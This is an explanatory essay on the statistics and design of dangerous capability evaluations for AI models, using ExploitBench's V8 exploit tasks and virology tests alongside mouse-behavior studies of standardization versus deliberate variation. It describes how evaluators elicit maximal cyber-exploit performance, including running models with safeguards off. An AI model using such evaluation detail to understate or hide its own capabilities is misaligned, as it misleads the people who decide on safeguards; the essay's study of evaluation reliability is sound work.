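# Deliberately varying conditions to make dangerous capability evaluations generalize

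## How dangerous capability evaluations are run and what is held fixed

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most evaluations concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or the automation of AI research. Companies run them on their most capable models before release, and government institutes and outside research groups run their own. The simplest are sets of questions with known answers. In others, the model uses a computer to work toward a goal for hours. In some of the most demanding tests, novices attempt part of a simulated attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the evaluator compares how often each group succeeds.

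Decisions about release and safeguards depend partly on the results of dangerous capability evaluations. Several large developers have published frameworks naming capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, and they use the evaluations to check whether a new model has any of them. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, a company can sometimes clear a weak model by showing only that it scores below an older one already judged safe. The company needs stronger evidence for a model closer to a capability threshold. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models that present systemic risk. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues note in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) that poor results could plausibly lead regulators to demand safeguards or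 withdraw a model from the market.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its September 1 report on testing the model, describes a typical decision. Anthropic sorts cyber risk into two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but still depends on people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model conducts whole operations alone and develops new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, approaching Tier 2, and because of the test results added filters against offensive cyber use to the public version, Claude Fable 5.1. Turning scores into a verdict involves judgment. When the successor model appeared in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the company's verdict on biological weapons but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

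### One evaluation from task to score

The cyber tests in the September card include ExploitBench, a benchmark that Lee and Brumley presented in *ExploitBench* (2026). It consists of 41 already patched flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript and WebAssembly engine. The model must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the machine.

Each run takes place in a container, an isolated software environment that holds the vulnerable version of V8, its source code and the usual debugging tools. A separate program, the runner, is the scaffold, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The runner sends the model a general message with instructions, then a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. These tell the model where the flaw is but give it no working attack to copy. In each turn, the model reasons, calls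 a tool (for example, to run a command or read a file) and receives the output.

The model can submit attempts any number of times to the grader, which is one of its tools. The grader runs each attempt against untouched copies of V8 and returns a list of flags. There are 16 flags in five tiers. The lowest tier requires only that the attempt reach the faulty code, and the next requires that it trigger the bug, for instance by causing a crash. The tiers above those require the exploit to read and write memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to confine damage, and then outside it. The top tier requires it to run code of the attacker's choosing. To test whether an exploit can read memory, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The grader does this in three rounds with different memory layouts and credits a flag only if all three succeed. A run ends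 when the model achieves code execution, uses up its 300 turns or stops on its own.

Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 five times on every flaw under each of two conditions, for a total of 410 runs. A condition is one full combination of prompt, scaffold, sampling settings, budget and scoring. In the plain condition, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt and earned 11.80 flags on average. In the other, the runner inserted a message to keep trying whenever the model stopped early, and the model earned 12.61 flags on average. Across both conditions, 222 runs ended in full code execution.

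### What the evaluator fixes, and why

The list of settings behind those numbers is long.

| Setting | Value in ExploitBench |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | One general message for every flaw, plus a template with slots for the flaw's name, description and patch |
| Answer format | A single self-contained script |
| Scaffold | The same runner for every model; in the plain condition, no coaching and no trimming of long conversations |
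| Tools | Six, identical for every model; commands time out after 60 seconds |
| Temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of each next word) | Lee and Brumley give no value |
| Number of attempts | Three runs per flaw for Lee and Brumley, five for Anthropic; unlimited submissions within a run |
| Budget | 300 turns, with no limit on tokens, time or money |
| Scoring | 16 flags, all checked by program |

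Most evaluators fix either a time limit or a token budget, which caps how much text a model may process and produce in one attempt. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley instead fixed the number of turns to make models easier to compare. Under a spending limit, models with higher prices per token can use fewer tokens, and prices across their nine models differed by an order of magnitude. Under a time limit, models on faster servers can do more. In ExploitGym, a similar benchmark they cite, the number of turns that models completed in the same two hours differed about eightfold. Fixing the number of turns doesn't equalize everything either, because the models in ExploitBench differed roughly threefold in how much text they produced per turn.

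Scoring can also vary unintentionally between models. In Anthropic's runs of ExploitGym, an AI judge decides whether a successful attack used the intended flaw. The judge is always the same model as the one being tested, so different models are scored by different judges.

Cost is another reason to keep to one condition. An average run of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in Lee and Brumley's study, cost about $204. Three runs on each of 41 flaws come to about $25,000, and testing each additional condition in full would cost about the same.

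Holding conditions fixed also makes comparisons between models more precise. If the prompt changed from run to run, the scores would vary more, and the evaluator would need more runs to detect a given difference between two models.

### Getting the number again, and getting it elsewhere

Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result when it reruns a test. Fixing the settings helps, but chance remains because a model produces different text each time. On flaws where a model gained some control of memory inside the sandbox at least once, it did so in about 60 to 80 percent of its runs. Paskov and colleagues cite an example from ordinary question answering, where ten runs of one science test with the same prompting gave noisy results.

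Paskov and colleagues define reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same data, methods, code and conditions. The stricter test is whether a different team can do so. For the public ExploitBench leaderboard, Anthropic ran its own Claude models and gave all results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Such a check can catch scoring errors and illegitimate successes, but only a new run by someone else would show that the score can be reproduced. Evaluators may also test different versions of the same model. The research group Epoch AI found that part of a dispute over how good Mythos Preview was at hacking arose because some evaluators had tested an earlier version.

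External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions in which the evaluator obtained it. Two teams could get nearly the same score even though a different prompt would have changed it. Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks, because their test uses a known build of V8 and a real attacker may not know which build the target runs.

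In a small biology example from the same September card, Anthropic had rewritten its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images about laboratory virology, to support newer models' reasoning settings. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, which is fair, since all four scores are far above the human experts' average of 0.221. The new implementation reversed the models' ranking without changing the conclusion about risk.

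### Average performance and strongest performance

An evaluator can try to estimate either how often the model succeeds on average across the prompts, tools and settings that people actually use, or the strongest performance that a capable misuser could obtain from it.

For dangerous capabilities, a model's best performance is usually the more relevant measure. The Frontier Model Forum describes "maximal capability evaluations", in which testers imitate particular adversaries, from amateurs using common tricks to well-resourced groups that can remove a model's safety training. Bringing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on cyber tasks with its safeguards off. For several of the biology tests, it used an earlier version without safety training because refusals would have lowered the scores.

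How evaluators combine runs depends on what they want to measure. Lee and Brumley's headline figure is best-of-three, meaning a flaw counts if any of three runs reached the capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke out of the sandbox on two flaws, in one of three runs for each. Both flaws count under best-of-three, whereas averaging the runs would count each as a third.

However, all three runs used the same prompt and runner, so taking the best result accounts for chance variation between runs but doesn't show what the model could do under other conditions. GPT-5.5 never achieved full code execution under the uniform runner, but it did so on one flaw when Lee and Brumley replaced the runner with Codex, OpenAI's own coding software.

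How an evaluator should treat a condition in which the model does badly also depends on the target. An estimate of average performance should weight that condition by how often people work that way. An estimate of strongest performance should drop it once the evaluator has found a better one, because a misuser would pick the better one too, and averaging the two would understate the danger. However, a maximum can only rise as the evaluator tries more conditions, so it means little until the evaluator specifies how much skill, time and money the imagined misuser has.

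### The parts of a score

A simple statistical model helps to keep these matters apart. Take one AI model, and let $Y_{ctr}$ be its score on task $t$ in run $r$ under condition $c$. Then

$$Y_{ctr} = \mu + \alpha_c + \beta_t + \gamma_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ctr}$$

A score is the sum of the overall mean, the effect of the condition, the effect of the task, an interaction between condition and task, and chance. In ExploitBench, the task effect is large for the publicly available models, which did much better on certain WebAssembly flaws than on flaws in V8's compiler. Mythos 5.1's gain of 0.81 flags with the keep-trying message estimates the difference between two condition effects. The interaction $\gamma_{ct}$ is the part of a condition's effect that differs between tasks. Chance covers the differences between runs that share a task and condition.

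Conditions can also affect some models more than others, which can change how the models rank. Standardization, the practice of holding conditions constant within a study, works well for rankings when a condition affects all models equally. For example, if a prompt lowers every model's score by the same amount, the differences between scores stay the same. In Lee and Brumley's plain condition, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 16 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 13. With coaching messages during the run, GPT-5.5 rose to 22 and Gemini fell to 8. Part of that fall may be technical, since connection failures that cut Gemini's runs short became about three times as common. Even so, which model looked stronger at this stage depended on the condition.

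Now suppose that an evaluator tests $C$ conditions on $T$ tasks with $R$ runs of each combination, and regards both conditions and tasks as random draws from larger sets. The average of all the scores estimates $\mu$ with an error whose variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_c}{C} + \frac{\sigma^2_t}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ct}}{CT} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{CTR}$$

Here $\sigma^2_c$ is the between-condition variance, which measures how much the true result differs from one condition to another. The other symbols stand for the variances of the task, interaction and chance terms. The number of runs $R$ appears only in the last term, so more runs reduce only the error due to chance.

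As an invented example, suppose success rates vary between conditions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and chance adds a standard deviation of 30 points to a single run, ignoring the task and interaction terms. Running 40 tasks five times each under one condition gives a standard error of 2.1 points from chance alone. Ten times as many runs would reduce that to 0.7, but the standard error of the result as an estimate of the mean over all conditions would fall only from 5.4 points to 5.0. If the evaluator instead spread the original 200 runs over five conditions, with one run per task in each, that error would be 3.1 points. This advantage depends on the assumed 5 points of variation between conditions. If the variation were half a point, spreading the runs would gain almost nothing.

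$\sigma^2_c$ belongs in the error only if the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about conditions beyond those tested. Anthropic's two ExploitBench conditions are fixed in the statistical sense, because the company wanted to know about those two in particular and its results describe only them. An evaluator who instead treats the chosen prompt as a sample from many that would have served equally well wants a conclusion about all of them, and needs to test several. With only one prompt, every score contains the sum $\mu + \alpha_c$, and repeating the test cannot separate the two terms. The prompts must also represent the larger set, which is doubtful if one engineer wrote them all in a few hours.

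Some scores are close enough to a threshold that a modest change in test conditions could move them across it. On one long virology task, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. That result didn't affect any decision, because Anthropic already treats models of this strength as able to help with known biological weapons. If a score fell just below a threshold that did affect a decision, the evaluator would want to know how far a different prompt or scaffold might move it. Animal researchers have argued since 2000 that tightly fixed conditions produce results that hold only under those conditions. Is the same true of safety results from capability tests, and does deliberately varying the conditions help?

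## Mice tested under identical conditions, and the case against standardization

Behavioral geneticists compare strains of laboratory mice to find out which behaviors depend on genes. Mice of the same inbred strain and sex are genetically identical. If two strains differ by more than the mice within each strain do, genes probably explain part of the difference. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, asked whether different laboratories would find the same strain differences. They ran the same tests at the same time in three North American laboratories, which they had made as alike as they could.

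### Three laboratories and one protocol

The laboratories were in Portland, Edmonton and Albany. *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior* (Crabbe, 2004), a lecture looking back on the trial, describes how the three researchers exchanged several hundred emails before settling on the same bedding, food, light cycle and cage-changing schedule. They built or bought identical apparatus and followed identical test protocols. All three laboratories bred their own mice of eight genotypes, starting the matings on the same day. They also received mice of the same ages from a breeder, because many researchers believed that the stress of shipping changed behavior. Most of the genotypes were inbred strains, but they included a hybrid and a mutant line lacking a working copy of one gene. *Can animal data predict human outcome?* (Martić-Kehl, Schibli and Schubiger, 2012), a review of animal research, adds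 that the experimenters even wore the same kind of gloves.

The 379 mice went through six tests: movement in an arena, the elevated plus maze, balancing on a rotating rod that speeds up, learning to escape from water, movement again after a cocaine injection, and a choice between plain water and an alcohol solution. The elevated plus maze is a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. Researchers treat time spent on the open arms as a sign of low anxiety.

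Many of the strain differences held across laboratories. Genotype was by far the most important variable for every measure except time on the open arms. The strains' preferences for alcohol followed nearly the same pattern in all three laboratories. Shipping the mice had almost no effect on any of the results.

The laboratory was the next most important variable. Mice seemed less anxious on the plus maze in Edmonton than at the other two sites. Responses to cocaine were harder to compare across strains, because only some strains reacted differently in Edmonton. This interaction between strain and laboratory meant that the size of the difference between strains depended on where they were tested. Martić-Kehl and colleagues note that small genetic effects were especially sensitive to the environment and handling.

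Crabbe and his colleagues never found out what caused the interactions. One likely cause is the person doing the test, since laboratories can't easily share an experimenter even when they buy the same equipment. Crabbe described a data set from Jeff Mogil's laboratory, where 12 experimenters had measured how quickly 8,034 mice of 40 genotypes pulled their tails out of hot water. Elissa Chesler and Mogil analyzed it with a program that repeatedly splits the data along whichever factor best predicts the result. The experimenter ranked as the most important factor, slightly ahead of genotype, and season, crowding in the cage and time of day also mattered a good deal. They then tested 192 new mice on a single day, with two experimenters, and confirmed that the experimenter, genotype and time of day were important.

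Crabbe warned against concluding that behavior is too variable to study. Strain averages for movement in an open arena, recorded in 1953, accounted for about 90 percent of the variation among the same strains in Edmonton in 2002, even though apparatus and procedures had changed. For the plus maze, results from 1993 accounted for only 37 percent, because three of the seven strains behaved very differently. How well a result generalizes therefore depends on what the researcher measures, and a test that gives consistent results in one laboratory may still give different results in another.

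### Würbel's argument

Hanno Würbel, who studies animal behavior, went further in a short article in *Nature Genetics* in 2000. Researchers generally assumed that tighter control of conditions makes results easier to reproduce. Würbel called this the standardization fallacy. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Animals respond to their environment, so the behavior of a mouse reflects both its genes and the conditions in which it lives.
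2. The effect of a treatment, or the difference between two strains, can depend on that response. It can therefore change from one environment to another.
3. Laboratories differ in ways that nobody can equate, such as the building, the air and the staff.
4. A laboratory that standardizes its conditions makes its own mice more alike, but it fits them to a combination of conditions that exists only there.
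5. Narrowing the conditions within a study therefore makes its result more precise and more local. Other laboratories become less likely to find the same thing.

Würbel (2002), in *Behavioral phenotyping enhanced*, treats the argument's starting point as basic biology, and hardly anyone disputes it. Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011) explain the later steps in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*. Conditions are generally more uniform within a laboratory than between laboratories, so strict control within each one pushes their results apart. Würbel told the journalist Katsnelson, in *Are lab standards harmful?*, that with perfect standardization and no variation, "every experiment turns into a single case study".

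Tighter control would shrink the chance term in the error formula for a capability score, but not the between-condition variance, $\sigma^2_c$. It would be a mistake to use the resulting small standard error to predict what another laboratory would find.

Only data can show how much the mistake matters, because Würbel's second step requires only that effects *can* change with the environment. If they rarely change by much, a result found in one environment will also hold in others, as was nearly the case for alcohol preference in Crabbe's trial.

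The claim that nobody can make two laboratories identical applies only partly to AI evaluations. An evaluator can send a colleague the container, runner and prompts as files, and the copy will match the original far more closely than the mouse laboratories in Edmonton and Albany matched each other. However, someone who misuses the model will use other prompts and tools, which evaluators cannot copy because they don't know them in advance.

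### Two strains that trade places

Biologists describe how a trait depends on the environment with a reaction norm, the pattern of traits that one genotype produces across a range of environments. On a graph of the trait against the environment, each genotype has its own line. If two lines are parallel, the difference between the genotypes is the same in every environment, but if they cross, the genotype with the higher trait value in some environments has the lower value in others.

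Suppose researchers at two laboratories place mice in an open arena and record how many seconds each mouse spends in the center, which cautious mice avoid. The laboratories differ only in their lighting. The scores below are invented, but the light levels come from a study by Richter and colleagues, which lists 20 lux for the Zürich laboratory and 120 lux for this test in Münster.

| | 20 lux | 120 lux |
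|---|---|---|
| Strain A | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Strain B | 45 seconds | 35 seconds |
| A minus B | +15 | −15 |

Bright light makes both strains more cautious, but it affects strain A much more. Let individual mice vary around their strain's average with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and let each laboratory test 16 mice per strain. The standard error of the difference between strains is then

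$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{16} + \frac{10^2}{16}} \approx 3.5 \text{ seconds}$$

Each laboratory finds a difference more than four standard errors from zero, but one reports that strain A is bolder and the other that strain B is. Both are right about their own conditions, so testing more mice under those conditions would make each laboratory more certain of its result without resolving the disagreement.

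A third laboratory uses the same number of mice but tests half of each strain under each light. On average it finds no difference between the strains, but the difference changes by 30 seconds from dim to bright light, with a standard error of about 7 seconds, which is clear evidence of an interaction between strain and light. The analysis has to take the light into account. If the researchers pool all the mice of each strain, the effect of the light looks like random variation between animals, and the standard error of the average difference rises from 3.5 seconds to 6.25.

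The third laboratory discovered the effect of lighting on the ranking only because it happened to vary the light. If it had varied the bedding instead, it would have reported whichever ranking its own lighting produced. So deliberate variation helps only when it includes the factors that change the result.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 swapped ranks in this way when Lee and Brumley added coaching messages to ExploitBench, though failed connections may explain part of Gemini's drop.

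### The first tests of deliberate variation

Würbel's remedy was heterogenization, which means deliberately varying conditions within a study according to a plan. The first test of it, in 2009, reused data from a study published in 2004 on whether richer cages disturb behavioral tests. The data covered 432 mice of three strains, kept in three laboratories under different cage conditions. Richter, Garner and Würbel sorted these mice into virtual experiments, some containing only mice from the same conditions and others mixing mice from several. They then counted false positives, defined as strain differences that other virtual experiments failed to reproduce. Würbel told Katsnelson that the standardized versions gave "almost 10 times as many false positives".

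That figure needs some caution because the mixing was done by regrouping existing data, years after the tests. Virtual experiments that all draw on the same three laboratories contain a similar blend of conditions, so they should tend to agree with one another, whether or not a fourth laboratory would agree with them. Martić-Kehl and colleagues tried a similar regrouping in medical imaging, comparing how much of a radioactive sugar the tissues of male and female mice absorb. They saw a trend in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant, and they suspected they had tested too few animals.

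Würbel also explained to Katsnelson how a researcher could plan the variation from the start. With 16 treated mice and 16 controls, the researcher could use two ages and two kinds of cage instead of one of each. This makes four combinations, each with four treated mice and four controls. The analysis compares treated mice with controls within each combination and averages the four differences. Statisticians call this blocking, and it removes the variation that age and cage cause.

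Würbel said that the design needs no extra animals. This is true for estimating the average effect, because all 32 mice contribute to it. But the effect within any one combination is estimated from only eight mice, so its standard error is twice as large. A small varied study can therefore show that an effect holds on average across four sets of conditions without showing whether one of the four is an exception.

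In a commentary published with the reanalysis, Richard Paylor objected that researchers still had no practical way to add variation to their experiments. Richter, Garner, Auer and colleagues (2010) answered in *Systematic variation improves reproducibility of animal experiments* with a new experiment on two strains of mice, which they ran four times. According to Innovations Report's *Intentional variation increases result validity in mouse testing*, the runs stood in for four laboratories and differed in background noise, lighting, cage size and the age of the mice. In each run, the researchers kept one group of mice under identical conditions and divided another among four combinations of two ages and two kinds of cage enrichment (objects placed in the cage).

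They wanted to know whether the difference between the strains stayed the same across the four runs. For each of 36 behavioral measures, they calculated an F ratio for the interaction between strain and run:

$$F = \frac{\text{variation in the strain difference from run to run}}{\text{variation expected from differences between individual mice}}$$

A value near 1 means the strain difference varied between runs no more than chance would predict, and a large value means the runs gave inconsistent results. The varied design did much better on this measure, and in their 2011 article Richter and colleagues called its reproducibility "almost perfect".

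An F ratio can fall for two reasons, however. The strain differences may have become more alike from run to run, which lowers the numerator, or the mice within each run may have become more varied, which raises the denominator. More variation within runs makes a result less certain and so harder for the next study to contradict, but it brings the researcher no closer to the true difference between the strains. Richter and colleagues describe heterogenization as working by raising the variation within experiments relative to the variation between them.

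The test was also favorable to the varied design. The researchers chose how the runs would differ, and one of those differences, age, was also one of the two factors that the design varied. Real laboratories differ in ways that nobody chose, and when the group repeated the comparison in six of them, the effect of varying conditions was too weak to make up for the differences between laboratories.

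### What 36 correlated measures can prove

Jonker, Guenther and colleagues (2013), in *Does systematic variation improve the reproducibility of animal experiments?*, challenged the statistics of the 2010 experiment. Richter and colleagues had compared the two designs as if their 36 F ratios were independent pieces of evidence, but many of the measures were closely related. A mouse exploring the edge of an arena cannot be exploring the center at the same time, so two measures from one test may record nearly the same thing. Measures from different tests are also related, because a mouse that is bold in one test is often bold in the next.

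Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. A simple formula shows how much it can matter. If $m$ values all have the same variance and every pair of them has correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent values. With 36 values and an assumed correlation of 0.3, that comes to about three. A test that counts them as 36 will find significant differences far too often.

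Jonker and colleagues grouped the measures by how strongly they were correlated, picked variables they could treat as independent, and repeated the comparison. They could no longer detect a difference in reproducibility between the standardized and the varied design. In their view, the data did not support the claim in the title of the 2010 paper.

Their result doesn't show that the two designs perform equally well, because a comparison based on a handful of variables could easily miss a moderate advantage. The experiment also contained only one set of four runs, and choosing different variables wouldn't fix that. A convincing test would need many such sets, or at least runs in laboratories that differ as real ones do. After the reanalysis, the 2010 experiment is best read as a promising pilot study.

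Evaluators can make the same error with capability tests. An exploit in ExploitBench can't trigger a bug without reaching the faulty code, so the flags for those two steps are strongly related. An evaluator who treated all 16 flags as independent evidence that one prompt works better than another would greatly overstate the evidence. Treating several flaws in the same part of V8 as independent would also overstate it, but less severely.

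In the same issue of *Nature Methods*, Wolfinger published a separate reanalysis of the 2010 data, and Würbel, Richter and Garner published a reply. The research program continued after this exchange. In *Systematic heterogenization for better reproducibility in animal experimentation*, Richter (2017) still considered some of the first studies very promising but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make the approach both practical and effective.

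Jonker and colleagues also worried that if researchers adopted heterogenization too early, they might see less need to repeat varied experiments, believing the results were already reproducible. With fewer repetitions, real effects are easier to miss. An AI company that has tried five prompts of its own could likewise feel less need for an outside team to repeat the test.

### Standardizing first and extending later

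A researcher can accept that standardized results may hold only under the conditions tested and still think that standardization is the right place to start. Van der Staay, Arndt and Nordquist (2009), in *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders*, propose working in stages, with researchers first repeating the original study as closely as they can, under standardized conditions, to find out whether the result is real. In their view, it makes no sense to speculate about whether a result applies outside the laboratory before someone has shown that it holds inside.

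Researchers vary an experiment only after repeating it under the same conditions. They may alter one detail of the procedure, or systematically vary the animals' housing, age or sex, or the test conditions. They may also study the same ability with a different test, for example by measuring spatial memory in three kinds of maze. In a cyber evaluation, this would mean rerunning the same container and prompt, then changing the prompt or the scaffold, and finally moving to another benchmark for the same skill.

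The main advantage of standard conditions is that failures are easier to interpret. If a result disappears after a researcher changes the cages, the cages are the most likely cause. If a study varies several things from the start and finds no average effect, the treatment may do nothing or may have opposite effects under different conditions, and with small groups researchers often can't tell which. Standard conditions also let researchers compare results across laboratories and over many years, much as an AI company needs an unchanged test to compare a new model with its predecessor. Van der Staay and colleagues agree that a standardized study may produce a finding specific to its conditions, but they expect the problem to show up as soon as someone tries to replicate the study or changes the conditions.

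That depends on someone doing the follow-up work. Richter and colleagues point out that animal research rules require scientists to avoid unnecessary duplication, on the assumption that the first result will hold elsewhere. Evaluators of AI models have their own reasons to stop early, since each further condition costs money and a release date may be close.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss combinations. Suppose a new scaffold and a larger token budget help a model only when used together. An evaluator who tries each change separately will see no improvement. Van der Staay and colleagues recognize that factors can interact in many ways, and their scheme allows varying two together at a later stage, but after those results the evaluator would need another reason to continue to that stage.

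That reason is much weaker when the first result is negative. Crabbe warns in the lecture that if a mutation's effect is not visible under the standard conditions, every laboratory that adopts those conditions will miss it. In mouse research, this usually means a missed discovery. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a negative result can help to clear a model for release, and if several evaluators used the same weak prompt, their agreement would look like confirmation. Working in stages is therefore better suited to a capability that has already appeared under standard conditions than to one that an evaluator hopes to rule out.

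## A simulation and four multi-laboratory trials of deliberate variation

Researchers can check whether an animal result depends on one laboratory's conditions by running the experiment in several laboratories. Because this is expensive, some have tried to imitate the differences between laboratories inside a single one by deliberately varying the animals, their housing or the test procedures. A large simulation supports using several laboratories, but in four trials that compared results across laboratories, deliberate variation within each laboratory brought little or no improvement.

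### Why larger samples can make an interval worse

In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (2018), Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues used data from 440 published animal studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer to examine how well a single-laboratory study predicts a treatment's effect. Their most detailed example is cooling the body after a stroke, which 50 studies had tested in rodents. On average, cooling reduced the volume of damaged brain tissue by 47.8 percent, which they treated as the true effect.

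To simulate a study in one laboratory, they picked one of the 50 studies at random. They drew values for 12 treated animals and 12 controls from normal distributions with that study's reported means and standard deviations, then calculated the treatment effect and its 95 percent confidence interval. To simulate a study in several laboratories, they divided the 24 animals among two, three or four of the studies. They repeated this 100,000 times and recorded the coverage probability, which is the share of intervals that contained the true effect and should be 95 percent if the intervals are sound.

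| Laboratories | Intervals containing the true effect | Studies finding no significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

Most single-laboratory studies correctly detected that cooling helps, but more than half of their intervals did not contain the size of the benefit. Adding a second laboratory improved coverage the most. Coverage also rose with the number of laboratories for each of the other 12 treatments.

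More animals did not solve the problem. In the simulation, larger samples made coverage worse, and a short derivation explains why. Let $\theta$ be the average effect over all laboratories. The effect in one particular laboratory is $\theta + u$, where $u$ varies between laboratories with standard deviation $\tau$. An experiment there adds a sampling error $e$, whose standard deviation is the standard error $SE$. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it contains $\theta$ only if $u + e$ lies between $-1.96\,SE$ and $+1.96\,SE$. If $u$ and $e$ are independent and normal, their sum has standard deviation $\sqrt{SE^2 + \tau^2}$, and therefore

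$$\text{coverage} = 2\Phi\left(\frac{1.96 \cdot SE}{\sqrt{SE^2 + \tau^2}}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

If laboratories do not differ, $\tau$ is zero and the formula gives 95 percent. Coverage of 48 percent implies that $\tau$ is about 2.9 times the standard error. This is an approximation because the 50 studies had different standard errors and their effects may not be normally distributed. Using four times as many animals would halve the standard error but leave $\tau$ unchanged, so coverage would fall to about 26 percent. The table starts from the simulated 48 percent for 24 animals and uses the formula for the other sample sizes.

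| Animals in total | Interval extends to either side by | Standard deviation of the estimate around $\theta$ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.96 τ | 1.11 τ | 61% |
| 24 | 0.68 τ | 1.06 τ | 48% |
| 48 | 0.48 τ | 1.03 τ | 36% |
| 96 | 0.34 τ | 1.01 τ | 26% |

The estimates get slightly closer to the true effect as the sample grows, although Voelkl and colleagues describe the larger studies as less accurate. The intervals shrink much faster than the errors do, so a larger study gives a false impression of certainty.

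Averaging explains part of the gain from adding laboratories. With $k$ laboratories, the differences between them contribute $\tau^2/k$ instead of $\tau^2$ to the variance of the estimate. If the intervals had kept the same width, coverage would have been about 61 percent with two laboratories and 74 percent with four. The simulated figures are higher because the intervals also became wider. They widened because the analysis had no separate term for variation in the treatment effect between laboratories, so it counted that variation as variation between animals. Voelkl and colleagues argue that the wider intervals fairly represent the true uncertainty.

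In small studies, wider intervals lead to more missed effects. With only 12 animals in total, the share of studies that missed the effect rose from 30 percent in one laboratory to 36 percent in three. As a rule of thumb, Voelkl and colleagues suggest that spreading an experiment over several laboratories is worthwhile when the same number of animals in one laboratory would have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Capability evaluators probably face a similar trade-off. If an evaluator can do only a few runs, spreading those runs over many conditions might make them more likely to overlook a dangerous ability.

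Researchers can also correct a single laboratory's interval without running the experiment elsewhere. Voelkl and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kafkafi and colleagues to do this with an estimate of $\tau$ from earlier studies. In the notation above, the interval would extend $1.96\sqrt{SE^2 + \tau^2}$ to either side. For the cooling studies with 24 animals, that would make it about three times as wide and restore coverage to 95 percent. The method needs a reliable estimate of $\tau$, which researchers lack for most animal experiments.

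The simulation probably overstates how much a planned trial would gain from adding laboratories. The published studies used different strains, sometimes different species, and different procedures. In the median data set, differences beyond chance made up 85 percent of the variation in results. Laboratories that used one strain and one protocol would differ less, so adding more would help less. The simulated laboratories also came from the same pool that defined the true effect, so their average was bound to approach it as their number grew. This is a fair way to measure how much several laboratories help, but it does not show whether one laboratory can create the same variety. Voelkl and colleagues considered that an important goal for later research.

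### Two ages and two kinds of cage in six laboratories

The 2010 experiment that had seemed to support deliberate variation took place in one laboratory, and a reanalysis later weakened that evidence. For their 2011 trial, Richter and colleagues used six laboratories, in Giessen, Münster, Munich, Mannheim, Utrecht and Zürich. Each laboratory ordered 64 female mice, half from each of two inbred strains, C57BL/6 and DBA/2, and ran the same experiment twice, with 16 mice per strain each time.

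In the standardized version, all the mice were 12 weeks old and had nesting paper in their cages. In the heterogenized version, the mice were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or climbing structures, which made four combinations. The laboratories shared a supplier, a housing schedule and test protocols, but each used its own rooms, staff, food, lighting and apparatus, as separate research groups normally would.

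Five behavioral tests yielded 29 measures. For each measure, the researchers calculated the same kind of F ratio as in 2010. A value near 1 means a consistent strain difference. The ratio averaged 6.3 in the standardized version and 4.8 in the heterogenized one. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it was no longer significant when the analysis accounted for the cages' positions in the rack (p = 0.076).

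Under both designs, the strain difference varied between laboratories far more than chance would predict. In the standardized version, DBA/2 mice stretched forward cautiously more often than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen but less often in Munich. In the heterogenized version, DBA/2 mice spent more time exploring a new object in Giessen but less in Zürich. A researcher in any of these cities could have published a significant result that a researcher in another would have contradicted.

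Even the small improvement is doubtful because the analysis treats 29 related measures as independent evidence, a problem that Jonker and colleagues later raised in their criticism of the 2010 experiment. Six of the measures record how the mice explored the same object, a pine cone on a metal plate, and account for almost the entire gap between the two averages. The average F ratio over the other 23 is about 4.75 under both designs.

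Richter and colleagues concluded that varying age and cage enrichment had not made the mice different enough to represent the range across six laboratories. They considered wider age gaps and longer housing periods, but these would have made the method less practical. Instead, they suggested looking for factors with a stronger effect on behavior, such as the time of testing, background noise or light.

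### Several experimenters and several breeders

The person who handles the mice was an obvious factor to vary, since the experimenter had mattered more than the genotype in Mogil's hot-water data. In *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in Bern, Münster and Osnabrück, again by comparing C57BL/6 and DBA/2 mice.

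In each laboratory, four people ran the complete experiment one after another, each with about 12 mice per strain. The researchers then built the two designs from the data. The standardized design used all the mice from one randomly chosen experimenter, and the heterogenized design used four mice per strain from each of the other three. None of the experimenters knew which design their mice would belong to. Since they worked at different times, the heterogenized design also mixed testing dates.

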